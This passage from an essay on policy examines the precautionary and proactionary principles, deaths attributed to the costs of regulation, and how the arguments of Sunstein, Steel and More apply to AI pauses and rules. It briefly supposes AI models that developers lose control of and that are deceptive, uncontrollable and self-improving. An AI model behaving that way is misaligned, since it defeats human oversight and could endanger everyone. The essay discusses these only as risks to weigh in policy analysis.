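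This part of the objection also strengthens the case for regulation. If good health raises income, a rule that keeps workers healthy raises their earnings and, by Wildavsky's own argument, makes them safer in other ways too. An estimate that counts the rule's cost but not the wages it protects will exaggerate *M*.

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of money by studying people who receive it by chance, and Broughel and Viscusi collected many of their results. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winners had lower mortality. A later Swedish study found no evidence that winning affected adult mortality or health care use, though winners' mental health improved. In American counties where Native American casinos opened, mortality was 2 per cent lower four or more years afterwards. But after a change in American pension law gave people born before 1917 larger payments than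 those born just after, the better-paid group had higher mortality.

Broughel and Viscusi replied that many of the studies finding no effect covered only a few years, or only adults, while money may matter most in childhood. Controlling for education also removes most of the effect of income, but they pointed out that children from richer families get more education, which may be one way money protects them. Both replies are reasonable. They also imply that many of the induced deaths would come decades after the rule. That delay makes the deaths harder to check and gives governments time to prevent some of them.

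Viscusi's formula avoids the problem of interpreting the correlation, but it still rests on two causal assumptions, that people who lose income buy less health care and that the care they give up would have saved lives at a known rate. The second Swedish lottery study casts doubt on the first assumption, at least in a country where the state pays for most treatment. The second assumption may make the formula overstate how much money people can lose safely. One estimate for American states that extended public health insurance to more poor people put the cost at under $900,000 per life saved, compared with $9.4 million in the formula. If poor people who lose income give up care that saves lives at such a low cost, the cutoff for them is far below $75 million.

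### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

A sudden rise in the national price of electricity provides a cleaner test, because a household's poor health does not affect that price. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied such a rise in Japan in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Fossil fuels replaced them and electricity became more expensive, so people used less energy. Neidell and colleagues found that this caused more deaths in very cold weather, and estimated that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did.

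This is better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor neighbourhoods because it links a specific cost to a rise in deaths through a specific change in behaviour. It may understate the harm, since an estimate of deaths from higher prices leaves out the air pollution from burning more fossil fuel. But it does not establish a general value for *D*, because spending less on heating in winter is more dangerous than cutting the same amount from a holiday budget.

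The comparison with the accident is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown, because closing the other reactors could only prevent a future accident. *S* in the formula is therefore the number of deaths those reactors would have caused had they kept running. The shutdown was a deadly mistake if that number was close to zero, but it might have been worth even a large number of deaths from cold if the earthquake had revealed a serious weakness in many other plants. Neidell and colleagues' estimate of deaths from higher electricity prices doesn't show which was true. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021 as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, with the precautionary principle dropped from its title.

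The government could also have subsidized heating for people at risk and raised the money through taxes. The country would still have paid for the replacement fuel, but probably with fewer deaths.

### Who pays, and who gets paid

The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on how a rule's costs are distributed. In *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations*, Keeney (1997) used data on individuals instead of the census tracts from his first study. He found that about $5 million of cost induces one death if everyone pays the same amount, compared with about $11.5 million if people pay in proportion to their incomes. A rule costing $230 million would therefore induce about 46 deaths in the first case and 20 in the second.

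A given loss takes a larger share of a poor person's budget. John Graham, the head of Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, told Reason that many regulatory costs fall most heavily on the poor. If poor and minority people bore a disproportionate share of those costs, he thought it very likely that regulators were killing more people than they saved. This is a serious objection to a rule that raises the price of food or electricity, but a weaker one to a rule that reduces a large AI company's profits, unless the company can pass the cost on to its customers or workers.

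Most of what a company spends on compliance is income for somebody else. If a factory buys a filter to meet a pollution rule, its owners are poorer, but the workers who make the filter earn wages they can spend on their own health. Counting the factory's whole bill as a loss would ignore those wages.

The country still loses whatever else the workers could have made. In a healthy economy they would probably have earned similar wages elsewhere, so the value of that forgone output is a fair measure of the rule's cost. In a recession, when they might otherwise have been unemployed, the loss is smaller. Fines and taxes transfer money between people and use up labour and materials only in their collection. *M* should therefore measure the resources a rule uses up and the output it prevents, which may differ greatly from what companies report spending. Builders and operators can also be injured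 while installing the equipment needed to comply.

In 1999, Kuchler and colleagues estimated that a proposed ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico would prevent about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning. Using Keeney's figures, they also estimated that the income fishermen lost would induce between 8 and 12 deaths. On those numbers, the ban would save five to nine lives a year, and more if the higher recent cutoffs are right. But it could still be unfair to fishermen and their families, who would bear most of the induced deaths while the ban protected people who eat oysters.

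### The drugs that did not arrive

Some of the largest losses a rule causes never appear as spending. After thalidomide, the American drug amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over clinical tests. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked whether patients had gained from the change. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not previously on the market) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

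Drug discovery might have slowed even without the amendments, so Peltzman built a statistical model from 1948–1962 data to predict the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments. He also compared the United States with Britain. For every 100 new drugs that appeared on the British market, 113 appeared on the American market in 1960–61, but only 52 did in 1966–71.

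Fewer new drugs would have been an improvement if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients would abandon a useless drug as they gained experience with it, and he found that demand for drugs introduced before the amendments hardly fell over four years. Hospitals, which he expected to be more expert buyers, at first bought relatively few of these drugs but doubled their share within four years. He also used the American Medical Association's evaluations to estimate the waste on ineffective new drugs at about $17 million a year before the amendments and $3 million after. He concluded that the law had reduced waste mainly by reducing the number of new drugs, good and bad, much as an arbitrary quota would have.

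Peltzman estimated the net loss to consumers at roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. The figure measures consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for the missing drugs and what they would have paid, and does not count deaths. He left the effect of the amendments on drug safety to another study and warned readers against "a too literal interpretation" of his estimates.

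The fall in new drugs is too large to dismiss, but its cause is less certain than he suggested. His model used only 15 years of data. The thalidomide disaster might also have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law, though the comparison with Britain partly answers that objection, since doctors had prescribed thalidomide there too. His measure of waste depends on doctors recognizing an ineffective drug from experience, which they may not be able to do if most patients would have recovered without it.

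Later writers made bolder claims. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reported the $300 million to $400 million as a cost "in terms of sickness and death". Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who blame the amendments for "six decades of lost lives". These writers may be right that people died for lack of drugs that companies never developed, but Peltzman's 1973 paper does not show how many.

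Nor can Keeney's divisor turn Peltzman's loss into deaths. A patient who dies because a cure does not exist may have lost no income at all. Such deaths need a separate term in the formula:

net lives saved = *S* − *M*/*D* − *F*,

where *F* is the number of people whom the forgone products would have saved. For a rule that delays a useful technology, *F* could be much larger than *M*/*D*, and estimates of what delaying AI would cost depend heavily on it. It is also harder to measure, because someone has to judge how well an absent product would have worked.

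### What the calculation needs

For the oyster ban, analysts could estimate the fishermen's losses and count cases of food poisoning. They can't count the lives saved by rules against rare disasters in the same way. Broughel and Viscusi describe how analysts of counter-terrorism rules instead calculate how many attacks a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. That calculation doesn't show whether the rule prevents any attacks.

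The same calculation can be made for a technology that might cause a catastrophe. If a rule costs $10 billion a year and each $100 million induces one death, the rule causes 100 deaths a year, leaving aside forgone products. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, the rule breaks even by reducing the yearly chance of it by 1 in 100,000. In the notation used earlier for AI safety rules, *r* × *p* must be at least that large. No record of past disasters could show whether a rule had achieved so small a reduction, and even for common air pollution the EPA's estimates could not exclude zero. Regulators can use the calculation to find how much a rule must reduce the risk to break even, but they need other grounds for believing that it would.

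The method also assumes that very small losses add up to deaths. If 20 million people each pay $5 for a rule, the total is $100 million, which the formula converts to one death. Portney and Stavins objected in 1994 that only large losses, such as losing a job, were likely to harm anyone's health. Broughel and Viscusi replied that even a tiny increase in risk produces deaths when enough people share it. They are right if the risk rises steadily with each dollar lost, but nobody can observe the effect of losing $5.

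The cutoff above which a safety rule's cost causes more deaths than the rule prevents is estimated from small changes in income, so it applies only to small changes. Broughel and Viscusi calculated that if the United States spent its entire national income on preventing accidental deaths, of which there were about 136,000 in 2014, it would induce slightly more deaths than it prevented. But a country that spent its whole income this way would have nothing left for food, and far more people would die. The same limit applies to estimates of a rule's benefits when the disaster it might prevent is very large. A hundred scattered deaths leave a country's farms, hospitals and factories working, whereas a catastrophe could destroy them, along with the wealth that helps keep people safe.

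## Sunstein's argument that precaution forbids every option

If a safety rule can kill people through its costs and side effects, the strong precautionary principle ought to forbid the rule as well as the danger it was meant to prevent. Sunstein made this the centre of his 2003 article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, arguing that the strong principle forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. He developed the argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and called the principle incoherent. Wildavsky had earlier complained that precaution leads governments to bad decisions, but Sunstein argued that governments could not make any decision if they took the strong principle literally.

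### The argument and the arsenic case

By the strong principle, Sunstein means a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He adds a low threshold of scientific plausibility, since nobody thinks one person's worry is enough. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that creates a plausible risk of harm.
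2. Not regulating creates such a risk.
3. Regulating creates such a risk too.
4. The strong principle therefore forbids both.

Supporters of precaution already believe that not regulating is risky, so Sunstein focuses mostly on the risks of regulating. A rule may deprive people of a benefit, as when drug testing delays a cure. It may also cause a risk-risk trade-off, in which reducing one risk raises another. For example, the American government tried to ban most asbestos products, but some of the substitutes were also known to cause cancer. Low levels of ozone near the ground seem to damage health, but there is evidence that this ozone also protects people against skin cancer and cataracts. Finally, Sunstein cites the deaths that Keeney and others attributed to the cost of regulation. He does not endorse any of their estimates. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe such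 deaths occur, because the strong principle applies even without proof.

His arsenic example combines several of these risks. In 2001, the American government was deciding whether to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Keeping the old limit might have caused as many as 112 deaths a year, so the strong principle forbids keeping it. But the new limit would cost more than $200 million a year, and by Keeney's first estimate, that expense would kill about 28 people. The head of the EPA also warned that the expense of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells that contained more arsenic. The strong principle therefore forbids the new limit as well. A compromise at 20 parts per billion would carry some of each risk, so the principle would forbid that too.

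The argument works even if these estimates are far too high. With the later cutoffs of Broughel and Viscusi, the cost of the new limit would cause only about two to four deaths a year, but the strong principle makes no exception for small numbers. Because the argument doesn't depend on how many people die, it can't show that the new limit was a mistake, only that a government needs some other way to choose.

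### The same steps applied to an AI pause

Suppose a government is deciding whether to order developers to stop training AI models more capable than today's until somebody shows that such models are safe. If it lets training continue, criminals might use the new models for cyberattacks, or developers might lose control of them. These risks are plausible, so the strong principle forbids continuing.

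However, a pause might delay medicines that the new models would have helped to discover. Developers in countries without a pause might take the lead and be less careful. Some workers might lose their jobs and suffer the health effects that Keeney described. None of this is certain, but the strong principle doesn't require certainty, so it forbids the pause as well. It would also forbid a licensing scheme that slowed development without stopping it, because it would leave some of the danger and lose some of the benefit.

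A supporter of the pause could object that the Wingspread statement is about activities that threaten harm, and that training a model is an activity while a pause is only the absence of one. A government that pauses AI leaves people with the diseases they already have but does not give them new ones. This reply is reasonable where the only harm is a lost benefit, but weaker where the rule changes what people do, as with the families who dug contaminated wells and drank worse water because of a rule.

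If the principle is meant to protect people's health, supporters who give this reply also need a reason to count deaths from a new technology and ignore deaths from the lack of it. They can count every risk, in which case the principle forbids every option, or they can count only some risks and defend their selection. Sunstein thought that most supporters counted only some risks without defending the selection, because they hadn't noticed they were making one.

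### Why people think the principle gives guidance

Sunstein traced this selection to five habits of thought. Most of his examples concern excessive fear, but Sunstein (2006) wrote in *Misfearing* that people also neglect serious risks. Several of the five habits could make someone too hopeful about AI as easily as too frightened.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades. Films about rebellious machines or one widely reported accident could exaggerate the fear of AI in this way. But the heuristic can also lead people to underestimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster, because they have no example to remember. People who live on a flood plain are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and people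 who use a helpful chatbot every day may dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe for the same reason.

Probability neglect means focusing on how bad or good an outcome would be and giving little thought to how likely it is. Sunstein describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance of the penalty was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so people barely distinguished a remote chance from a near certainty. Someone frightened that AI could cause human extinction might make the same mistake, and so might someone excited that it could cure ageing. Sunstein points out that lotteries succeed partly because people imagine winning and ignore the odds.

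Loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain, mostly increases fear of new technology. People see a job lost to AI as a loss but an undiscovered medicine as only a missing gain. But this depends on what people are used to. Once a hospital relies on an AI system, switching it off will feel like a loss, and the same bias will favour keeping it even if it proves dangerous.

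Sunstein also blames a belief that nature is benevolent. In a survey he cites, 85 per cent of toxicologists rejected the common idea that natural chemicals are usually less harmful than man-made ones. This belief matters less for AI because AI doesn't replace anything as obviously natural as organic food. The belief could still make people accept deaths from old diseases more readily than deaths from a new machine.

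The nearest equivalent among optimists is the belief that society will recover from whatever happens. Sunstein criticized Wildavsky for a similar view, writing that "some systems are resilient, but many are not", and that nobody can tell which is which without looking at the facts. He regarded a general preference for resilience as a rule of thumb that favours inaction and may reflect unrealistic optimism. Wildavsky allowed exceptions, but the criticism is fair when people repeat his slogans without them.

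System neglect, Sunstein's term for overlooking side effects, can distort both fear and hope. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region. Many, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters by treating one problem at a time. For instance, they added cattle without foreseeing the overgrazing. Those who succeeded either took small, reversible steps or considered all the effects together. In AI policy, supporters of a pause may overlook what developers in other countries would do, while enthusiasts may think of the drugs a model could design and forget that it could also design poisons.

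Opinions can change quickly when a precaution's side effects become visible. In 1993, New York parents wanted the city to remove asbestos from its schools, although a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. They turned against the removal when they learned that it would close the schools for weeks.

A danger may be real even if a bias explains why somebody fears it. Sunstein thought that probability neglect affected public opinion on global warming, but he also thought the facts seemed to justify aggressive controls. Similarly, a person might fear AI because of a film and still be right about the risk.

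### Setting thresholds for harm and evidence

The philosopher Neil Manson had already suggested a way to avoid this paralysis. In "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002), he argued that all versions of the principle have the same three parts. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence of it there must be, and a remedy specifies what to do when a case meets both conditions. Sunstein's strong principle fills in the parts with almost any harm, almost any evidence and strict regulation. Nearly every course of action meets conditions that loose, which is why the principle forbids them all, but a version with tighter conditions need not do so.

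Suppose a rule requires a developer to withhold a product only when experiments show that it could kill a million people, and only until the developer fixes the fault. Researchers then find by experiment that a new AI model can guide a novice through making a virus that could cause a pandemic. Under the rule, the developer must withhold the model. The same test applies to delay. Patients and businesses may lose something by waiting a few months, but if nobody has comparable evidence that the wait could kill a million people, the rule forbids only the release.

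Sunstein partly anticipated this reply. He quoted the law professor Richard Stewart, who had distinguished four versions of the principle by what they require. The mildest only stops governments from treating uncertainty as a bar to regulation. A second adds a margin of safety, and a third requires the best available technology. The strictest prohibits an activity until its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk. Sunstein added that a version could simply require companies to disclose possible risks. It is hard to argue that a disclosure rule forbids every option, because disclosing a risk rarely creates another one as serious.

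Thresholds don't always work. If delaying AI for several years would cause a million deaths, a long pause would meet the same damage threshold as the disaster it was meant to prevent. Limiting a rule to catastrophes doesn't help either if mere possibility counts as evidence, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe that follows from either choice. An official who sets the thresholds after seeing the case can also get whatever answer he wants. The thresholds therefore have to be demanding, and a government has to fix them in advance.

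Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, deals more directly with remedies that cause harm. He keeps the three parts and adds a proportionality requirement with two tests. A remedy is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also condemn it. It is efficient if no other consistent remedy would achieve the same aim at lower cost.

Nuclear power shows how the tests work. A country might ban reactors because there is plausible evidence that they could do serious harm. The ban is inconsistent if the country will burn coal instead, because there is equally plausible evidence that coal could do serious harm. Stricter reactor designs might pass the test, and so might a ban combined with enough solar power. If both pass, the country should choose the cheaper one. A pause on AI in one country would be inconsistent if there were equally good evidence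 that less careful developers abroad would take over and cause the same disaster. An international pause with inspections might pass, provided its other side effects did not reach the same threshold.

Proportionality would also have helped with a case that Sunstein uses against precaution. Europe set strict limits on aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen found in nuts and cereals. Analysts expected the limits to prevent only one death a year, in a region where 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the European Union by 64 per cent. Anyone applying Steel's tests would have to ask whether a looser limit could have prevented almost as many deaths, and how the lost income would affect African farmers.

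Steel also argues that the other side's approach can cause paralysis. Under his "Meta-Precautionary Principle", decision-makers should avoid any rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A government that won't act until it has reliable probabilities is following such a rule, and with a new technology it may wait until after a disaster.

Sunstein accepted that amendments of this kind could remove the paralysis, but he thought the amended principle would be much less distinctive and would come to resemble an ordinary weighing of benefits and costs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists this charge of redundancy as a main objection in its own right. The charge is only partly right about Manson and Steel. Their rules do require officials to look at both sides, but the rules differ considerably from ordinary weighing under uncertainty, because an official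 can decide that the evidence has passed a threshold without giving the danger an exact probability or putting a price on the lives at stake.

### Whether cost-benefit analysis does better

Mandel and Gathii (2006), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis versus the Precautionary Principle*, accepted that Sunstein's critique of the precautionary principle had merit but attacked his proposed replacement. In the 2003 article, Sunstein had offered no replacement and had only urged officials to consider the whole range of effects. *Laws of Fear* defended cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate all of a rule's gains and losses and compare the totals. In *Costs and Benefits* (2005), a chapter of that book, Sunstein justified the method as a correction for bias rather than as a route to economic efficiency. If vivid examples have misled people about a risk, an estimate of the actual harm can correct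 their view. He did not want the totals alone to determine whether a rule was adopted, since a rule that helps the poor might be worthwhile even if the rich lose somewhat more.

Mandel and Gathii replied that Sunstein's proposals did not solve the known problems of cost-benefit analysis. They also thought he had not shown how democratic deliberation would work in practice, or how social values would enter into decisions about threats. They recommended rebuilding the precautionary principle so that his criticisms no longer applied.

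Sunstein's own arsenic figures illustrate the first complaint. The stricter limit would have cost about $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives, which works out to between $1.8 million and $40 million per life. The Department of Transportation's later figure of $9.4 million per life falls within that range, so the limit's benefits would exceed its cost at the high estimate of lives saved but not at the low one. The range is this wide even though arsenic is one of the most familiar poisons in the world. For an AI catastrophe, analysts don't have even a range that most of them accept, so the result would depend mainly on the probability they chose.

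Another review of *Laws of Fear*, by Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil, supports the complaint about values. They argued that people's fears come from their cultural commitments rather than from mistakes in reasoning. Sunstein answered that cultural differences largely result from the limits on people's reasoning, because people pick up their beliefs about risk from those around them. If his critics are right, showing people the same cost figures will not be enough to settle disagreements about AI that come from different values.

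These objections weaken cost-benefit analysis more than they weaken Sunstein's main argument. Faults in cost-benefit analysis don't make the strong precautionary principle coherent, and even a rough analysis makes officials list side effects they might have forgotten. Sunstein also acknowledged in *Laws of Fear* that a government may do best to eliminate the worst case when the harm could be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities.

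### Which AI rules the argument defeats

Sunstein's argument refutes a rule that forbids every course of action with a plausible risk. It does not refute the weak form of precaution, which Sunstein accepts, or a strong rule with well-chosen thresholds. It also does not support continuing AI development, because the rule it refutes would forbid that too. A critic who uses the argument only against an AI pause ignores the risks of continuing, which is the kind of selective attention to risk that Sunstein objected to.

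Most of the AI rules that governments have proposed do not take the strong form. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, not to prove that nothing can go wrong. An opponent may still argue that such duties do more harm than good, but that argument requires evidence of the harm, not just a charge of incoherence. A pause with a fixed end does not take the strong form either. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The letter came closer to the strong form when it added that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

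The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 comes closest. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support. Like the Wingspread statement, it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, and its remedy matches the strictest of Stewart's four versions. But it applies to one technology, and its supporters fear particular harms, up to human extinction. They can consistently believe that building such a system is more dangerous than waiting, without claiming that every risky activity should stop. Steel's consistency test is harder for them to meet, because they would need to show that a ban would not lead to the same disaster another way, such as by driving the work into secret laboratories.

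## The proactionary principle and the burden of proof

If the strong precautionary principle can't tell a government what to do, the government needs another rule. Max More designed his proactionary principle as a replacement. It puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. He has since applied it to AI, where two of its rules conflict.

### From seven rules to ten

In February 2004, More's Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation in Texas, held the Vital Progress Summit, which produced the principle. Keynote participants, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, objected to the use of precaution against biotechnology. *The Proactionary Principle*, a post on the longevity website Fight Aging!, welcomed the principle as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapies and longer lives.

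More's first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) had seven rules, and its opening summary set out duties only for people considering restrictions. Version 1.2, from July 2005, extended the duties to people deciding whether to develop or deploy a technology. More also softened the instruction at the end of the summary. In 2004 it was to "protect" people's freedom to innovate, and in 2005 it was to give that freedom "a high priority".

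The revision added rules on forecasting methods, openness, simplicity and later review. That November, More (2005) posted an almost final text of *The Proactionary Principle*, with ten rules, to a transhumanist mailing list. He condensed the rules to five in a 2013 chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*. In every version, the burden of proof stays on those who want a restriction.

### What the rules require

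Max More wanted officials to judge risks by the available science rather than popular perception. According to the 2005 texts, officials should choose disinterested experts, publish their forecasting procedure and appoint a devil's advocate. These methods could correct some of the biases Sunstein described, but they help less when a technology is so new that the experts have little evidence.

Officials also have to estimate the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology and the risks of whatever would replace it. According to Econlib (2007), opportunity cost underlies the principle. A related rule requires officials to treat natural and technological risks equally. A government considering limits on AI in medicine would have to count deaths from the diseases that AI might help to treat. It also could not use the existence of natural viruses as a reason to ignore an engineered one.

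The rule on proportion permits restrictions only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". Officials should then discount the harm if people could adapt to it, and restrict no more than necessary. In 2013, More gave the example of a drug that causes birth defects but greatly helps people who aren't pregnant. Doctors now prescribe thalidomide to such patients.

More's requirement that a harm have both significant probability and severity causes trouble with rare disasters. Suppose an accident that would kill a billion people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected loss is a million lives, yet an official might decide that 1 in 1,000 is not a significant probability and permit the activity. More gave no figure for "significant". His summary, however, favours measures in proportion to probability and magnitude together, which could justify a strict rule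 in the same case.

Finally, decision-makers should set a trigger for revisiting their decision once conditions may have changed. This could keep a temporary AI pause from becoming permanent through neglect. Reviewing a decision to permit something is less useful if the harm is already irreversible.

More (2006) applied the rule on proportion to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. He worried most about military and terrorist uses, and pointed out that no terrorist would submit a device to a regulator for approval. He suggested industry standards, self-regulation and published scorecards as alternatives to restriction. His point about terrorists is weaker for frontier AI, since a regulator can at least find the large companies that build the leading models.

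### Known dangers and irreversible ones

Two of More's rules matter most for AI. The triage rule gives "known and proven threats" to health and the environment precedence over hypothetical risks. The ranking rule sets priorities among possible measures by putting immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent impacts before transient ones.

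Under More's rules, an AI catastrophe that killed most of humanity gets high priority because it would be irreversible, but low priority because the risk is still hypothetical, since no AI system has caused such a catastrophe. Seasonal influenza certainly kills people every year, but most patients recover and so does society. If a government had money for only one programme, More's rules would conflict over which to fund.

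More's text gives some support to putting known threats first, but it isn't conclusive. In the 2004 draft and the July 2005 revision, triage was a separate rule, listed before the ranking rule. An official could read the triage rule as the way to decide which threats deserve attention, and use the ranking rule only to choose among measures against those threats. The government would then not address the risk of an AI catastrophe until it had dealt with every proven threat to health, so it might never address it.

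In November 2005, More merged the two rules into one with parts lettered (a) to (e). Part (d) puts known threats before hypothetical ones, while irreversible impacts come before transient ones only at the end of (e). This again suggests that the priority for known threats takes precedence, but he never wrote that earlier parts always override later ones. A strict order would be absurd, because (c) puts immediate threats before distant ones, so catching a cold tomorrow would outrank a deadly epidemic next year. The 2013 chapter drops the letters and lists the priorities in a single sentence without ranking them.

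Part (e) also tells officials to prefer the measure with the "highest expectation value", which could resolve the conflict. Suppose one programme would save 1,000 people from a known disease, and another, for the same money, would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by 1 in 100,000. The second saves 10,000 lives on average, so it should come first even though the disaster is hypothetical. But there may be no sound basis for the figure of 1 in 100,000, and an official who doesn't trust it still faces the original conflict.

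More's commentary in the 2013 chapter favours triage. He wanted people to concentrate on "established and highly probable risks" and to discuss extinction by a superintelligent AI without becoming obsessed with it. He also complained that precautionary rules mention irreversible harm without explaining irreversibility, though his own rule doesn't explain it either. The writer Kevin Kelly adapted More's principle in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*. His five rules avoid the conflict between giving priority to known threats and giving priority to irreversible ones by keeping only the first.

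### Two errors and what they cost

A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator can then err by permitting a harmful technology or by blocking a good one. Animal tests can lead to both errors. Tests on mice might have led regulators to approve thalidomide, and tests on guinea pigs might have led them to reject penicillin, which More notes is toxic to guinea pigs. Demanding stronger proof of safety makes regulators less likely to permit harmful technologies but more likely to block good ones.

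How strong the proof should be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the chance, on present evidence, that a technology is harmful. Let *L* be the loss from permitting it if it is harmful, and *B* the benefit lost by blocking it if it is not. Permitting has an expected loss of *pL* and blocking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, so blocking is the better choice when

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*).

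If wrongly permitting a technology would be as bad as wrongly blocking it, a regulator should block it only when it is more likely to be harmful than not. If wrongly permitting it would be 99 times as bad, any chance of harm above 1 per cent justifies blocking it. The strong precautionary principle sets this threshold near zero for every technology, while More's principle, like Thierer's presumption in favour of innovators, starts from a high one. Neither starting point suits every case, because a faulty photo editor and a faulty frontier AI model could do very different amounts of damage.

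*B* and *L* also depend on whether the regulator can correct its error. A regulator can permit next year what it blocked this year, so *B* is only what people lose by waiting. It can also withdraw most products, in which case *L* is only the harm done before withdrawal. If the harm is catastrophic and irreversible, withdrawal doesn't reduce it, and a much smaller chance of harm is enough to justify a short delay. But delay can also do irreversible harm, because patients can die before a cure is approved. More stressed that a few decades of slow progress could decide whether people now alive live or die.

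More's burden of proof has a better defence than a general appeal to freedom, which is that officials notice the harm from technologies they allow more easily than the benefits lost from those they block. People injured by a bad drug can testify against the official who approved it, but nobody can identify the people a missing drug would have saved. If officials therefore undercount *B*, a presumption in favour of innovators corrects the mistake. This defence is weaker for unprecedented disasters, because officials may also undercount *L* when there are no past victims to remind them.

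The phrase "burden of proof" also combines two questions: who has to collect the evidence, and who loses if it is inconclusive. Developers usually know their product best and can test it most cheaply. A law could therefore make AI companies test their models and publish the results, but still require the regulator to show that a model is dangerous before blocking its release. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, wanted companies to bear the burden of proof and complained that OpenAI and others had released their tools without having to establish that they were safe. Compulsory tests would meet part of that complaint without reversing More's presumption.

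### Fuller and Lipinska on testing in the real world

Steve Fuller, a sociologist, and Veronika Lipinska took the idea further in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They expected the division between precautionary and proactionary politics to replace the one between right and left. In earlier work that Holbrook and Briggle discuss, Fuller described proactionary policymakers as seeking the best available opportunities. Decision theorists call this strategy maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is and however bad the option's other possible outcomes are. More's rules are more cautious because they require officials to weigh probabilities and harms.

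Fuller also gave the state a larger role than More did. He wanted a welfare state that would reward people for taking risks and protect citizens from the results, and he preferred to put the state, rather than profit-seeking companies, in charge of risk-taking. This partly answers Short's objection that Wildavsky neglected people injured by new technology.

*The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, a Breakthrough Institute interview about the book, explains why a society might accept more risk. When researchers combine nanotechnology, biotechnology, neuroscience and computing, so many variables interact that only the real world is an adequate testing ground. Kelly's essay makes a similar argument about cars. People first worried that the engine would explode or the brakes would fail. The pollution, traffic jams and changes to cities appeared only once cars were common, so a small trial would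 have missed them.

If a technology's worst effects appear only when nearly everyone uses it, that is a good reason to keep watching it after its release, but it also undermines the case for trial and error. Wildavsky's safeguard was to sample the unknown in small doses. Small doses can't reveal such effects, so a society has to expose everyone to discover them. Societies survived doing this with cars, and a welfare state can support the victims of road accidents, but it could not support the victims of an AI catastrophe that destroyed the state.

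### Whether the two principles decide anything

Holbrook and Briggle suspected that people often use the precautionary and proactionary principles to disguise values they already hold. Their main example is fracking, the injection of fluid at high pressure to release oil and gas from rock. For an environmentalist the worst outcome is pollution, and for an investor it is a poor return, so both can call their opposing policies precautionary. They also noted that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking but proactionary about solar and wind power.

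Holbrook and Briggle concluded that the precautionary and proactionary principles can guide judgement but should not serve as decision procedures. They thought the two differed only in how much knowledge they require before action, because Max More, who proposed the proactionary principle, did not advocate acting in total ignorance.

The conflict in More's priorities supports this criticism. Someone who fears AI can cite the priority for irreversible impacts, while an enthusiast can cite the priority for known threats. But the criticism is weaker against the burden of proof. If the evidence about a new model is inconclusive, a presumption in favour of the developer leads to release, and a presumption against leads to delay. The choice of presumption matters most for new technologies, because they have the least evidence.

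### More on AI risk and the cost of holding back

More addressed AI catastrophe in a 2023 essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", which the futurist David Wood quotes and criticises in *The rise of AI* (2023). More took a list of eight conditions for such a catastrophe from the writer Rohit Krishnan, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If all eight must hold, multiplying their probabilities gives a small number. At 50 per cent each, for example, the result is about 0.4 per cent.

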